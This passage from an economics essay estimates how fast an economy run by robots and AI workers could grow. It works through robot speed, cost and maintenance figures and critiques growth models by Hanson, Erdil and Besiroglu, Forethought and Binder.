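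Rivière and Denain conclude that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and that few trials show a robot handling objects or working in places it hasn't trained on. The best performers are specialized machines. For example, Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows and picks varied goods, works at close to human speed, and roboticists put the reliability of such warehouse systems above 99 percent.

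Batteries also limit working hours. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, while wheeled robots run for 10 to 20 hours. A walking robot that worked for two hours and then charged for one would spend a third of its time charging. Owners could avoid most of this downtime by swapping batteries or plugging in a robot that stays in one place.

### How many workers one robot replaces

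These measurements can be combined into a rough estimate of a robot's output:

workers replaced = (hours run per year ÷ 2,000) × speed × success rate × share of tasks covered

The first case below uses the weekday schedule from the BMW trial and the speed and success rate from Figure's parcel sorting. None of these trials measured what share of a person's job the robot could do, so the 50 percent in the first case is an assumption. The second case uses the assumption from the growth papers that a robot matches a person in every way and never stops working.

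| | Current evidence | Growth papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours run per year | 2,600 | 8,760 |
| Speed relative to a person | 25% | 100% |
| Success rate | 95% | 100% |
| Share of tasks covered | 50% (assumed) | 100% |
| Workers replaced | 0.15 | 4.4 |
| Price of the robot | $130,000 | $30,000 |
| Capital cost per worker-equivalent | $840,000 | $6,800 |

The capital cost per worker differs about 120-fold. The robot's price accounts for a factor of about four, and its lower output accounts for the remaining factor of 28. If a full-time worker produces $60,000 a year, the current robot produces about $9,300, or 7 cents a year per dollar of its price, before repairs and power. That is well below the 20 to 45 cents estimated for industrial robots. At a price of $30,000, the same robot would produce 31 cents per dollar.

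Simple multiplication probably overstates the value of current robots. A robot that can do half the tasks at a workstation may not replace half a worker, because someone still has to be there for the rest. A failed attempt can also damage a part or stop a production line, which costs more than the time lost on the attempt.

A robot running nonstop at 25 percent of human speed would do about as much as one person working full time, provided it could do the whole job unattended. Low speed is therefore a less important gap to close than reliability and range of tasks.

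### Todd's projection and the learning curve

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd projects what humanoids would cost if they became capable enough for mass use. He starts from a price of about $100,000 and yearly production of about 10,000 robots, and assumes costs fall by 20 percent each time production doubles.

This pattern is called a learning curve. Companies that make more of a product find cheaper methods, buy parts in bulk and justify buying specialized machinery. In its simplest form:

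new cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and 0.8^10 is 0.107, so the cost falls to about $10,700. Todd rounds this to $10,000, which he says is about the cost of making a car.

He takes the 20 percent rate from solar energy and notes that estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 percent. After ten doublings, the robot would still cost $60,000 at a 5 percent rate, but $600 at 40 percent.

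Unitree's accounts allow a rough test. The table combines yearly revenue from 张, *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (2026), with margins from 郑, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (2026). Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* gives the number of robots sold in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 number is the three-year total of 5,632 from China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), minus the sales for 2023 and 2024.

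| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Gross margin | Production cost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | $86,000 | 87.7% | $10,600 |
| 2024 | 410 | $37,800 | 69.3% | $11,600 |
| 2025 | about 5,200 | $24,100 | 63.2% | $8,900 |

Unitree's yearly sales rose a thousandfold, the same increase as in Todd's projection. The average price fell by 72 percent, but the production cost fell by only 16 percent, or about 2 percent per doubling of yearly sales. From 2024 to 2025, the production cost fell by about 7 percent per doubling. Some of that decline came from selling more of the smaller G1, so the cost of a robot of fixed size may have fallen even more slowly.

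This is a harsh test of the learning curve because the 2023 cost comes from only five robots, and because Unitree was already making similar motors and gearboxes for its four-legged robots. Its experience with those parts therefore grew far less than a thousandfold.

The result for the four-legged robots themselves is closer to Todd's. Their average price fell from 38,600 yuan in 2022 to 27,200 in the first nine months of 2025, while the yearly sales rate rose about tenfold. If the 2022 margin matched the 44 percent recorded for 2023, production costs fell by about 16 percent per doubling. Sales of cheaper consumer models may also explain part of this decline.

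At learning rates of 7 to 16 percent, a $100,000 robot would cost $17,000 to $48,000 after a thousandfold increase in production. Todd's $10,000 is therefore somewhat optimistic as a learning-curve forecast for full-size robots. But Unitree already makes small humanoids for less, so $10,000 is plausible if a robot strong and dexterous enough for ordinary jobs needs only slightly more expensive parts.

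Todd also considers a much lower price. A humanoid uses about a tenth of the material in a car, so he thinks its cost could eventually fall to $1,000, which he doubles to $2,000 in case precise hands and joints remain hard to make. The amount of material is a weak guide to the cost of precision parts, so this estimate has much less support than the first.

### From purchase price to hourly cost

A $10,000 robot used continuously for three years (26,280 hours) costs about $0.38 an hour, which Todd rounds to $0.40. He allows 33 percent of the purchase price a year for maintenance, which adds $0.38. Electricity adds about $0.03, because Tesla's Optimus draws around 0.3 kilowatts and power costs about $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The total is $0.79 an hour.

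Running the AI that controls the robot could at first cost far more than the robot itself. Todd assumes 180,000 tokens an hour, ten times the rate at which a person takes in or produces text, to allow for video and checking. At the price of OpenAI's o1 model, that came to about $10 an hour. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cost falls to about $1.10 after two years and about a cent after six.

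The $0.79 is the cost of an hour of robot time. At 25 percent of human speed and a 95 percent success rate, the robot would need 4.2 hours to do an hour of human work, at a cost of $3.30. That is still about a ninth of a $30 hourly wage, but it excludes supervision and interest.

### How much maintenance would a robot need?

One reader of Todd's essay objected that 33 percent is far too low for a machine that runs almost constantly. An average American drives about 45,000 miles in three years, while a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million, 22 times as many. If ordinary upkeep costs 10 percent of a car's price each year, the heavily driven car's upkeep would cost about 220 percent of its price each year. The reader expected such a car to wear out two engines and three transmissions, and added that a $10,000 office photocopier, which also has motors, cameras and computers, would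 need constant repairs if it ran day and night.

Todd replied that he had assumed a robot would last only three years, and it shouldn't need a huge amount of maintenance to last that long. If extra maintenance was worth paying for, it would make the robot last longer, reducing its hardware cost per hour. He expected repair shops to become as common as those for cars, so owners wouldn't have to fly in specialists. But he accepted that his estimate of the total hardware cost might be too low by a factor of two.

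If maintenance cost 220 percent of the purchase price each year, the robot would cost $2.92 an hour instead of $0.79. Doubling Todd's hardware and maintenance costs gives about $1.54 an hour. Maintenance is unlikely to stay at 220 percent, because an owner could buy two new robots a year for less. Some car upkeep also depends on age rather than mileage, and much of a repair bill is for human labor, which robots would do in a fully automated economy.

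The disputed maintenance cost, $3,300 or $22,000 a year, hardly matters for a robot that fully replaces a person, because such a robot would do roughly $260,000 of work a year. It matters more for a $10,000 robot that runs nonstop but has the speed, success rate and range of tasks in the current case. That robot would produce about $31,000 a year, and the higher maintenance cost would lengthen its payback time from about four months to over a year.

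Neither side can cite a humanoid with a long enough service record. The 1,250 hours at BMW equal about seven weeks of continuous use, or about 5% of the life Todd assumes. Figure reports that the forearm, which is tightly packed with wrist joints and electronics, failed most often there. The company then retired all its Figure 02 robots when a newer model arrived, so their short service is weak evidence of how long they could have lasted. Industrial arms often work for 12 years or more, so motors and gearboxes can last for years, but most of those arms don't have to walk or carry delicate hands.

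## Aggregate growth models that turn cost per worker into a doubling time

The one-capital growth rule treats machines as the only input to production. Economists more often use aggregate growth models, which calculate a whole economy's output from a few broad inputs, such as all labor and all capital. These models can include machine workers alongside ordinary factories and equipment, so economists can use them to estimate how fast an economy would grow if, for example, an AI worker cost $15,000.

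### Growth from falling computer prices

Economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) is one of the earliest models of this kind. In it, 1 percent more labor raises output by 0.25 percent, 1 percent more computers by 0.02 percent, and 1 percent more of all other capital by 0.5 percent. These add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only 71 percent. Hanson chose these diminishing returns to keep his growth estimates conservative.

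He assumes that the population grows by 1.5 percent a year, that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and that computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. As long as machines can't replace workers, output grows at:

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.50 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

The division reflects reinvestment. Extra output pays for more computers and other capital, which raise output again.

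Once intelligent machines are cheap enough to replace workers, the 0.25 for labor applies to machines that get cheaper as fast as computers do:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.50 − 0.27) = 45% a year

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

Neither the cost of a machine worker nor the savings share appears in this formula. The cost determines when machines start to replace people, but after that, long-run growth depends only on how fast the cost falls. If computer prices stopped falling, growth would drop back to 4.3 percent, even if machines did all the work. Hanson's result therefore doesn't apply to an economy with fixed technology.

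The growth estimate also assumes that machine workers get cheaper as fast as computers and that their bodies add no separate cost. Industrial robot prices fell by only about 9 to 11 percent a year between 1990 and 2005. If the cost of machine workers fell by 10 percent a year while the cost of ordinary computers kept falling at its faster rate, growth would be 19 percent a year and the doubling time would be 3.7 years.

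Small changes to the other inputs also affect the doubling time. If customers insist on human workers for some jobs, so that people keep a labor share of 0.05, it rises from 18 to 27 months. If labor, computers and other capital each count for 20 percent more, it falls to less than six months, because returns then diminish much more slowly.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. Shifting less than 1 percent of output from human workers to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and a slightly larger shift made growth accelerate without limit. Because the results are so sensitive to the size of this shift, the model can show that very fast growth is possible but can't give a reliable doubling time. Hanson left out depreciation and assumed that new capital is ready for use at once, and both choices make growth faster in the model.

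### The cost threshold for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology fixed and ask how cheap an AI worker must be for the economy to grow by more than 30 percent a year, which they call explosive growth. Their model is:

output = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L is the number of workers, human or AI, K is the value of all other capital, and A is productivity. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both L and K doubles output. This model doesn't have the diminishing returns in Hanson's model, so growth can continue even if nothing gets cheaper.

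They set A to about 2,337 using figures for the US economy in 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output.

Suppose the economy saves a share s of its output. A fraction f of the savings buys AI workers at a cost of c each, and the rest buys other capital. If nothing depreciates and both stocks grow at the same rate g, their yearly additions are:

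g × L = s × f × output ÷ c

g × K = s × (1 − f) × output

Solving these equations for L and K and putting the results into the production formula makes output cancel from both sides, which leaves:

g = A × s × f^0.7 × (1 − f)^0.3 ÷ c^0.7

Growth is fastest when f is 0.7, so that 70 percent of investment goes to AI workers and 30 percent to other capital. At that split, the two terms containing f multiply to 0.54, and the formula becomes:

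g = 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7

For g to be at least 0.3, c^0.7 can be no more than about 4,200 times s. Raising both sides to the power 10/7 gives the threshold:

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

At their estimate of $15,000 per worker, s^(10/7) must be at least 0.1. This requires a savings share s of about 0.2, which is in line with historical savings in Western countries. The economy would then double every 2.3 years.

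An AI worker that costs ten times as much requires five times the savings, because of the exponent of 0.7. A worker would cost $150,000 if matching a brain took 10^16 operations per second instead of the 10^15 that Erdil and Besiroglu take from Carlsmith. At that cost, the economy would have to reinvest all its output to grow by 30 percent, and Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth unlikely unless hardware gets cheaper.

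The threshold assumes negligible depreciation. If AI workers and other capital both depreciate by 30 percent a year, the economy must add 60 percent to each stock to grow by 30 percent, so the required savings share doubles to 0.4. Erdil and Besiroglu note that some East Asian economies have saved that much.

They also consider delays between saving money and having working equipment. In a simplified version with one kind of capital, growth becomes:

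growth with delay = (√(1 + 4 × g × delay) − 1) ÷ (2 × delay)

Here g is growth without the delay, and the delay is an average in years. A two-year delay reduces 30 percent growth to 21 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu regard this effect as small compared with the uncertainty in their other inputs. But a two-year delay also raises the savings share needed for 30 percent growth from 0.2 to 0.32. *GATE* models investment in more detail, with savings that respond to economic conditions and an extra cost for expanding capital quickly.

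### What the $15,000 covers

In the model, c is the price of adding one AI worker to a lasting stock. The calculation behind the $15,000 figure shows that it measures something else.

Erdil and Besiroglu start with an H100 chip that costs $30,000 and has a peak speed of 4 petaFLOP/s. They assume it runs at 40 percent of that speed for three years and uses $30,000 of energy. The $60,000 total buys about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, or 2.5 × 10^18 per dollar. They round this down to 2 × 10^18 and label it operations per dollar per year, but it is the total over the chip's three-year life.

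A brain-equivalent computer performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so $15,000 pays for one year of its work. The $15,000 is closer to a yearly wage than to a purchase price.

The chip's effective speed is 1.6 petaFLOP/s, enough for 1.6 brains. The cost per brain is therefore about $19,000 for the chip alone, or $37,500 with three years of energy. These costs require savings shares of about 0.23 and 0.38, respectively.

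The lower of these costs fits the model better because energy is a running cost that reduces yearly output rather than part of the purchase price. The energy allowance is also far too high. At the electricity price and cooling overhead in Epoch AI's data center model, a 700-watt H100 would use about $1,750 of electricity in three years.

But the $19,000 excludes the rest of the data center, and including it raises the capital cost to about $53,000 per chip. The peak speed of 4 petaFLOP/s also includes a rarely used speedup from skipping zeros. Without that speedup, a chip running at 40 percent of its peak supports only 0.8 brains, and the cost per brain is about $66,000.

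A further correction, for working hours, lowers the cost from $66,000 to about $15,000 per worker-equivalent. The 180 million workers in the model work ordinary hours, while a computer can run all year and do the work of 4.4 of them. The errors in the original figure therefore nearly cancel, and $15,000 is a reasonable purchase price for the computing if Carlsmith's central estimate is right.

Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robot bodies because mass production could make them much cheaper, though they mention that an industrial robot system for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. A $30,000 body that works nonstop would add about $7,500 per physical worker, for a total of $22,500. A $100,000 body would add about $25,000, for a total of $40,000, which is slightly more than the cost of the chip and its energy.

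The table applies the formula to each cost. The depreciation rates apply to AI workers and other capital alike.

| What the cost covers | Cost per worker | Savings share for 30% growth, no depreciation | With 10% depreciation | With 30% depreciation | Doubling time at a savings share of 0.2, no depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figure | $15,000 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 2.3 years |
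| Chip only | $19,000 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 2.7 years |
| Computing and a $30,000 robot body | $22,500 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 3.1 years |
| Chip and three years of energy | $37,500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 4.4 years |

The operating records of AI chips and industrial robots support the 10 percent depreciation column better than the 30 percent one. At 10 percent depreciation, 30 percent growth requires saving about a third of output, counting both a robot body and a data center to run it. That is more than Western economies usually save, but not unprecedented.

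Erdil and Besiroglu say they don't strongly endorse the calculation, because it simplifies so much. They hold the price of computing constant, although a rush to build AI workers could drive it up. They estimate that the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so the chip industry would first have to grow enormously.

Demand may also limit growth. When a population doubles, the economy can double by making more of the same goods for more people. AI workers don't consume anything in the model, so all the extra output must go to existing people, and it may be harder to keep raising their consumption without inventing better products. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that this limit is far off, because bringing everyone in a country up to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times without new technology.

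Some of the paper's simplifications make growth look too slow. Its authors expect hardware prices to keep halving roughly every 2.5 years, and AI workers might do more than people with the same amount of computing. Taking all their arguments together, they judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can automate nearly all work.

### Can cheap workers replace machinery?

The threshold's most important weakness is how freely it lets workers replace equipment. With the best split of investment, the economy spends $6,400 on other capital for each $15,000 AI worker. That $6,400 would have to cover the AI worker's share of every factory, power plant, mine and road. In 2019, the average US worker had $389,000 of other capital to work with.

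Under the production formula, each AI worker would still produce $32,000 a year, compared with $111,000 for a US worker in 2019. That is hard to believe for heavy industry. Smelting a metric ton of aluminum, for example, takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, according to *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, and adding workers at the smelter would not supply that electricity.

The formula allows this because its elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is exactly 1. As labor gets cheaper, the economy keeps replacing machinery with workers, with no limit. A more general formula lets the elasticity, written σ, take other values:

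output ÷ output in 2019 = [0.7 × (L ÷ L₀)^ρ + 0.3 × (K ÷ K₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

L₀ and K₀ are the workforce and capital in 2019. When σ is close to 1, this formula gives the same results as the original. When σ is close to zero, labor and capital work only in fixed proportions. For example, if each truck needs one driver, extra drivers are useless without more trucks.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for the US economy, but they use them in a separate argument about partial automation, not to calculate the threshold. The next table shows how those values would change the threshold, assuming AI workers cost $15,000 each, no depreciation, and the mix of workers and capital that gives the fastest growth.

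| Elasticity | Other capital per AI worker | Savings share for 30% growth | Doubling time at a savings share of 0.2 | Doubling time if owners reinvest everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | $6,400 | 0.20 | 2.3 years | 5.5 months |
| 0.87 | $11,000 | 0.25 | 2.9 years | 7 months |
| 0.45 | $61,000 | 0.58 | 6.7 years | 16 months |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | $389,000 | impossible | 12.6 years | 2.5 years |

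Across the range of published estimates, the elasticity changes the doubling time by a factor of more than two. This is a larger effect than changing the cost of an AI worker from $15,000 to $37,500, which changes the doubling time by a factor of 1.9 in the original model.

With fixed proportions, the cost of an AI worker has little effect on growth. If AI workers were free instead of costing $15,000 each, growth with full reinvestment would rise only from 27.5 to 28.6 percent a year. Even at $15,000, nearly all investment would go into the $389,000 of other capital that each worker needs, so the growth rate would depend mostly on how quickly that capital could be used to produce more of itself.

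The $389,000 is probably too high for this purpose. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* counts about $34 trillion of private equipment and structures plus the public infrastructure that industry uses, about half the $70 trillion in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Much of the difference is probably housing, which robots don't need. With $34 trillion of capital and the same output, the doubling time for fixed proportions and full reinvestment would fall from 2.5 years to 1.3.

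Nobody knows which elasticity would apply after full automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* points out that the available estimates come from small changes in wages, while full automation might cut the cost of labor by more than 90 percent. An industry that has replaced a few machines with workers may be unable to replace the rest.

However, labor can clearly replace some capital. The same post notes that US industry in the 1940s used more labor and less capital per unit of output than it does today. With cheap robot workers, some of those methods could become profitable again. An elasticity below 1 but well above zero is therefore more plausible than either extreme.

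Binder objects more broadly to adding up all labor and all capital in dollars. The totals treat bricklayers as interchangeable with barristers, and bulldozers with bridges. Fast growth requires bulldozers far more than barristers, and a model with only two inputs can't represent that difference.

These objections apply more to the doubling time than to whether automation raises growth. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production raises growth greatly in a wide range of models.

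### Two estimates based on factories and robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how quickly the number of robots could double at first, without choosing an elasticity. It assumes today's physical technology and plentiful AI to direct the robots. One estimate starts from the output of US factories, and the other from the wages a robot could save. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they have limited confidence in its methods.

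The factory estimate compares manufacturers' annual output with the capital they use. In 2022, US manufacturing had $2.6 trillion of value added (sales minus purchased materials and services) and used $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If factories made only factories and machines, they would take about two years to produce as much capital as they have now.

The note gives both amounts in billions instead of trillions, which must be a misprint. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion, and all private plant and equipment in the United States is worth about $27 trillion, according to *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*. At $5.4 trillion, manufacturing would hold a fifth of that total, which is plausible. The note's summary table also inverts both formulas, dividing yearly value by cost, though the calculations in the text are correct.

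Capital that produces 48 cents a year per dollar invested pays for itself in about two years. Under the one-capital growth rule, it doubles in 1.4 years if owners reinvest everything and nothing depreciates, or in 1.8 years with 10 percent annual depreciation. Two years is therefore a reasonable starting point for the doubling time.

The robot estimate starts with a US manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot does three times as much work because it runs day and night, and that this output doubles because AI directs the robot better than an average worker directs himself. The robot would therefore produce $240,000 a year and, at a price of $100,000, pay for itself in five months.

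Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen this doubling time considerably, because today's robot prices are based on factories that already exist. A manufacturer might spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, half of the factories would be less than a year old, and the robots made so far would have to cover most of the factories' cost. Davidson and Hadshar approximate this by taking the part of a robot's cost that comes from the factory and multiplying it by ten years divided by the doubling time. For a doubling time of two years, that part becomes five times as large.

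They settle on one to two years. The note doesn't say how much of a robot's price pays for factories, but the result depends on it. Setting the payback time equal to the doubling time T, in years, gives:

T = (5 ÷ 12) × [(1 − factory share) + factory share × 10 ÷ T]

T is 2.0 years if factories account for the entire price, 1.3 years if they account for 30 percent, and about 10 months if they account for 10 percent. The share should include the factories that make the motors, steel and electronics, so 10 percent is probably too low.

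Building quickly also costs more. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster. They expect the extra costs to be very large at that speed and small at a doubling time of two years, but they give no figures for either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gets a payback time of under six months, but its estimate excludes factory construction, including the extra cost of building quickly.

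The table shows how each estimate reaches about one year.

| Step | Factory estimate | Robot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ratio | About 2 years | 5 months |
| Building new factories | Slightly longer, no figure | 1 to 2 years |
| Replacing human workers and running nonstop | Shorter on balance, no figure | Already in the starting ratio |
| Better management and design by AI | 2 to 4 times shorter | 2 times shorter |
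| Result | About 1 year or less | About 1 year or less |

Only the starting ratios come fairly directly from data. Davidson and Hadshar chose most of the later adjustments by judgment, and the largest is the benefit of AI direction. For factories, they estimated it from productivity differences among existing workers and among existing firms. Output in some manual jobs suggests that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Multiplying the upper figure for workers by the figure for firms gives a sixfold gain. They reduced this to between two and four because sixfold seemed too aggressive when new factories are hard to build quickly.

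This probably still overstates AI's effect. Some firms are more productive because they have better locations or can charge higher prices, and AI management can't give every factory those advantages. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* attributes only about a third of the measured gap between factories to things AI could plausibly improve, such as management and research. Without any gain from AI, the factory estimate stays at about two years.

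AI direction enters the robot estimate twice. It doubles the robot's output in the starting ratio and later halves the cost of building a robot, on the assumption that half of that cost pays for human thinking. Both gains could be real, because operating robots and designing them are different jobs. Without them, the calculation above gives a doubling time of 1.9 years if factories account for 30 percent of the robot's cost, and 2.9 years if they account for all of it.

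The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support for a one-year doubling time than it seems, because both rely on a large, uncertain gain from AI direction. Without that gain, both give two or three years. Davidson and Hadshar also aren't fully consistent, giving a doubling time on the order of a year in the main text but a few years at the end of the appendix.

The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years during their booms. But each of those industries was small enough to draw workers, materials and money from the rest of the economy, which an entire economy can't do. Forethought expects the first robot factories to benefit in the same way, by taking over existing plants and using human workers.

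Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to increase after that. They estimate from past cost declines in other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If growth started at one doubling a year and its rate doubled after every three doublings, the first six doublings would take four and a half years instead of six. This acceleration depends on improving technology, so it isn't part of the initial estimate.

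The factory estimate also leaves out capital that manufacturers use but don't own. A factory buys electricity at a price that covers its supplier's costs and an ordinary return on the power plant. If factories double every year, the power plants, mines and railways that serve them must double too, and today's prices don't include the cost of expanding them that fast.

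## Input-output calculations of a self-reproducing economy

Input-output tables can account for the power plants, mines and railways missing from Forethought's factory estimate, because they record what every industry buys from every other industry.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. The Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) turns the answers into tables. The entries for aluminum smelting, for example, show how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar of aluminum. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. BEA takes years to compile the tables, so the latest detailed set covers 2017.

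A modeler can use these tables to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy with given production methods can grow if its owners reinvest all output.

### A two-good economy

Suppose that an economy makes only steel and machines, and that labor and ore are free. In a steelworks, one machine makes 20 tons of steel a year. In a machine shop, one machine makes two new machines a year, and each new machine takes 10 tons of steel to make. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

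Producing one machine a year takes half a machine in the shop and 10 tons of steel, which takes another half a machine in the steelworks to produce. Each machine can therefore produce one new machine a year. Machines wear out at 10% a year, so the growth rate is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 per year, and the economy doubles in about nine months.

An economy with 100 machines reaches this rate if it puts 50 in steelworks and 50 in shops. The steelworks make 1,000 tons, which is just enough for the shops to build 100 machines. Ten of those replace worn-out machines and 90 add to the stock. With 80 machines in shops and 20 in steelworks, the steelworks would make enough steel for only 40 new machines, and the stock would at first grow by 30 percent a year.

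Speeding up one industry raises growth less than proportionally. If the shops worked twice as fast, growth would rise only from 0.9 to 1.23, because steelmaking would still tie up as much equipment.

### The general calculation

With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping takes the form of a matrix equation:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output and g is the growth rate. Each column of A is one industry's recipe, the amount of every good it uses up per unit of output. (This A is a table, unlike the single output figure in the growth rule.) B gives the equipment and buildings the industry must hold per unit of output, and D gives the part of them that it must replace each year. The equation means that the economy uses everything it makes as materials, as replacements or as new capital. Rearranging gives:

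(I − A − D)^(−1)·B·x = (1 ÷ g)·x

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. An eigenvector is a list that a matrix only scales up or down, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, matrices of this kind have only one eigenvector in which every industry's output is positive. The von Neumann growth rate is one divided by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, and the eigenvector gives the mix of industries that can sustain this rate. In the steel example, the eigenvector is ten tons of steel for every machine.

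### Growth rates for 398 US industries

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the US economy in a four-part series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used 398 of the 402 industries in the 2017 tables. For capital, he combined BEA's figures on each industry's equipment and buildings with BEA's data on about 60 asset types, and matched each type to the industry that makes it. He also added roads, water systems and public power utilities, which private industry depends on but doesn't own.

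The growth rate depends on how heavily the economy uses its equipment. In a Census Bureau survey, manufacturers estimate how much they could produce on their existing shifts without idle machines, and how much in a national emergency. Emergency utilization means running around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance. In a final case, every plant runs all 168 hours of the week without stopping. Higher utilization reduces the capital needed per unit of output but not the materials, since a ton of steel takes the same amount of ore however long the mill runs.

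To replace workers, he added a robot industry and a data center industry. Robot makers buy machinery, electronics, vehicle parts and electrical equipment, and use factories like those that make cars. Other industries buy robot bodies for physical work and rent computing for all work. His central case uses the $30,000 robot and Carlsmith's central estimate of brain-equivalent compute.

| Utilization | Free labor | Priced robots and computing | Both at ten times the cost |
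|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production on existing shifts | 0.77 (0.9 years) | 0.72 (1.0 year) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Nonstop | 1.38 (0.5 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

The table gives continuous growth rates per year, with doubling times in parentheses. He expects a robot economy to run between the emergency and nonstop cases, because robots could do maintenance faster than human crews, but tools would still wear out and machines would still need to cool.

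He repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable, growth at current utilization ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54. The United States was also at 0.54 on this data, so its production methods aren't unusually favorable. He found no reliable data for China but told a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he would expect somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labor.

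These calculations give slower growth than single factories can achieve. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* observes that factories can usually double their capital in a few weeks to a few months, and suggests that an economy with machine labor might double every month or so. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that machine tool makers can produce enough to replace their capital in about four weeks. But a growing economy also has to expand everything that machine tool makers and their customers rely on, as in the two-good example, where the machine shops had to wait for steel.

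### Why machine labor costs so little

In the central case, a physical worker's share of a robot body costs about $7,500 and the computing about $3,300, for a total of $10,800. Dividing $34 trillion of private and public industrial capital among about 160 million US workers gives roughly $210,000 each. Robots and computing therefore add about 5 percent to the capital an automated worker needs, close to the 7 percent by which they reduce growth at emergency utilization.

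The mix of industries in the fastest-growing economy leads to the same conclusion.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centers | – | 0.5% |

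Robots and data centers together make up about 2 percent of output. Even if they cost nothing, the economy would still have to build factories, furnaces and power plants.

A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing cuts Binder's growth rate at emergency utilization from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 10 or 11 months to 18, so he overstates his result when he writes that it wouldn't affect growth significantly. Even the tenfold case assumes only $75,000 of robots per physical worker. Based on the trial evidence, a current humanoid costs about $840,000 per worker it replaces, which is far outside the range he tested.

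### When wear rises with use

These growth rates assume that a machine wears out at the same yearly rate however hard its owner runs it. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would fall by about 2.5 percentage points at emergency utilization and 9 points with nonstop running, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. With free labor and nonstop running, growth would be 1.29 instead of 1.38.

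Those two reductions imply that the capital loses roughly 7 or 8 percent of its value a year at current use. If wear rose as steeply as in Klarl's central case, growth would fall by about 5 percentage points at emergency utilization and 20 with nonstop operation. Even these estimates are probably too high, because buildings and pipelines decay mostly from weather and corrosion rather than use. The BEA rates behind the calculation also overstate wear because they include obsolescence.

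### Mining and energy

Rapid growth would force miners to dig poorer ore and drill deeper wells. To allow for this, Binder's series multiplies the capital that mining industries need per unit of output. Without this adjustment, growth at emergency utilization is 0.79. Doubling the capital needed for all mining, including oil and gas, reduces growth to 0.70. A fivefold increase reduces it to 0.50, and a tenfold increase to 0.32.

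Nearly all of the loss comes from oil and gas. Metals matter less, as the example of copper shows. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's capital means mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. The ore mined today contains about 0.5 percent copper, down from 2 percent in 1900, and after one doubling of the economy it would contain about 0.37 percent. Miners would then have to process about 1.4 times as much rock for each ton of copper, which would take about 1.4 times as much mining equipment.

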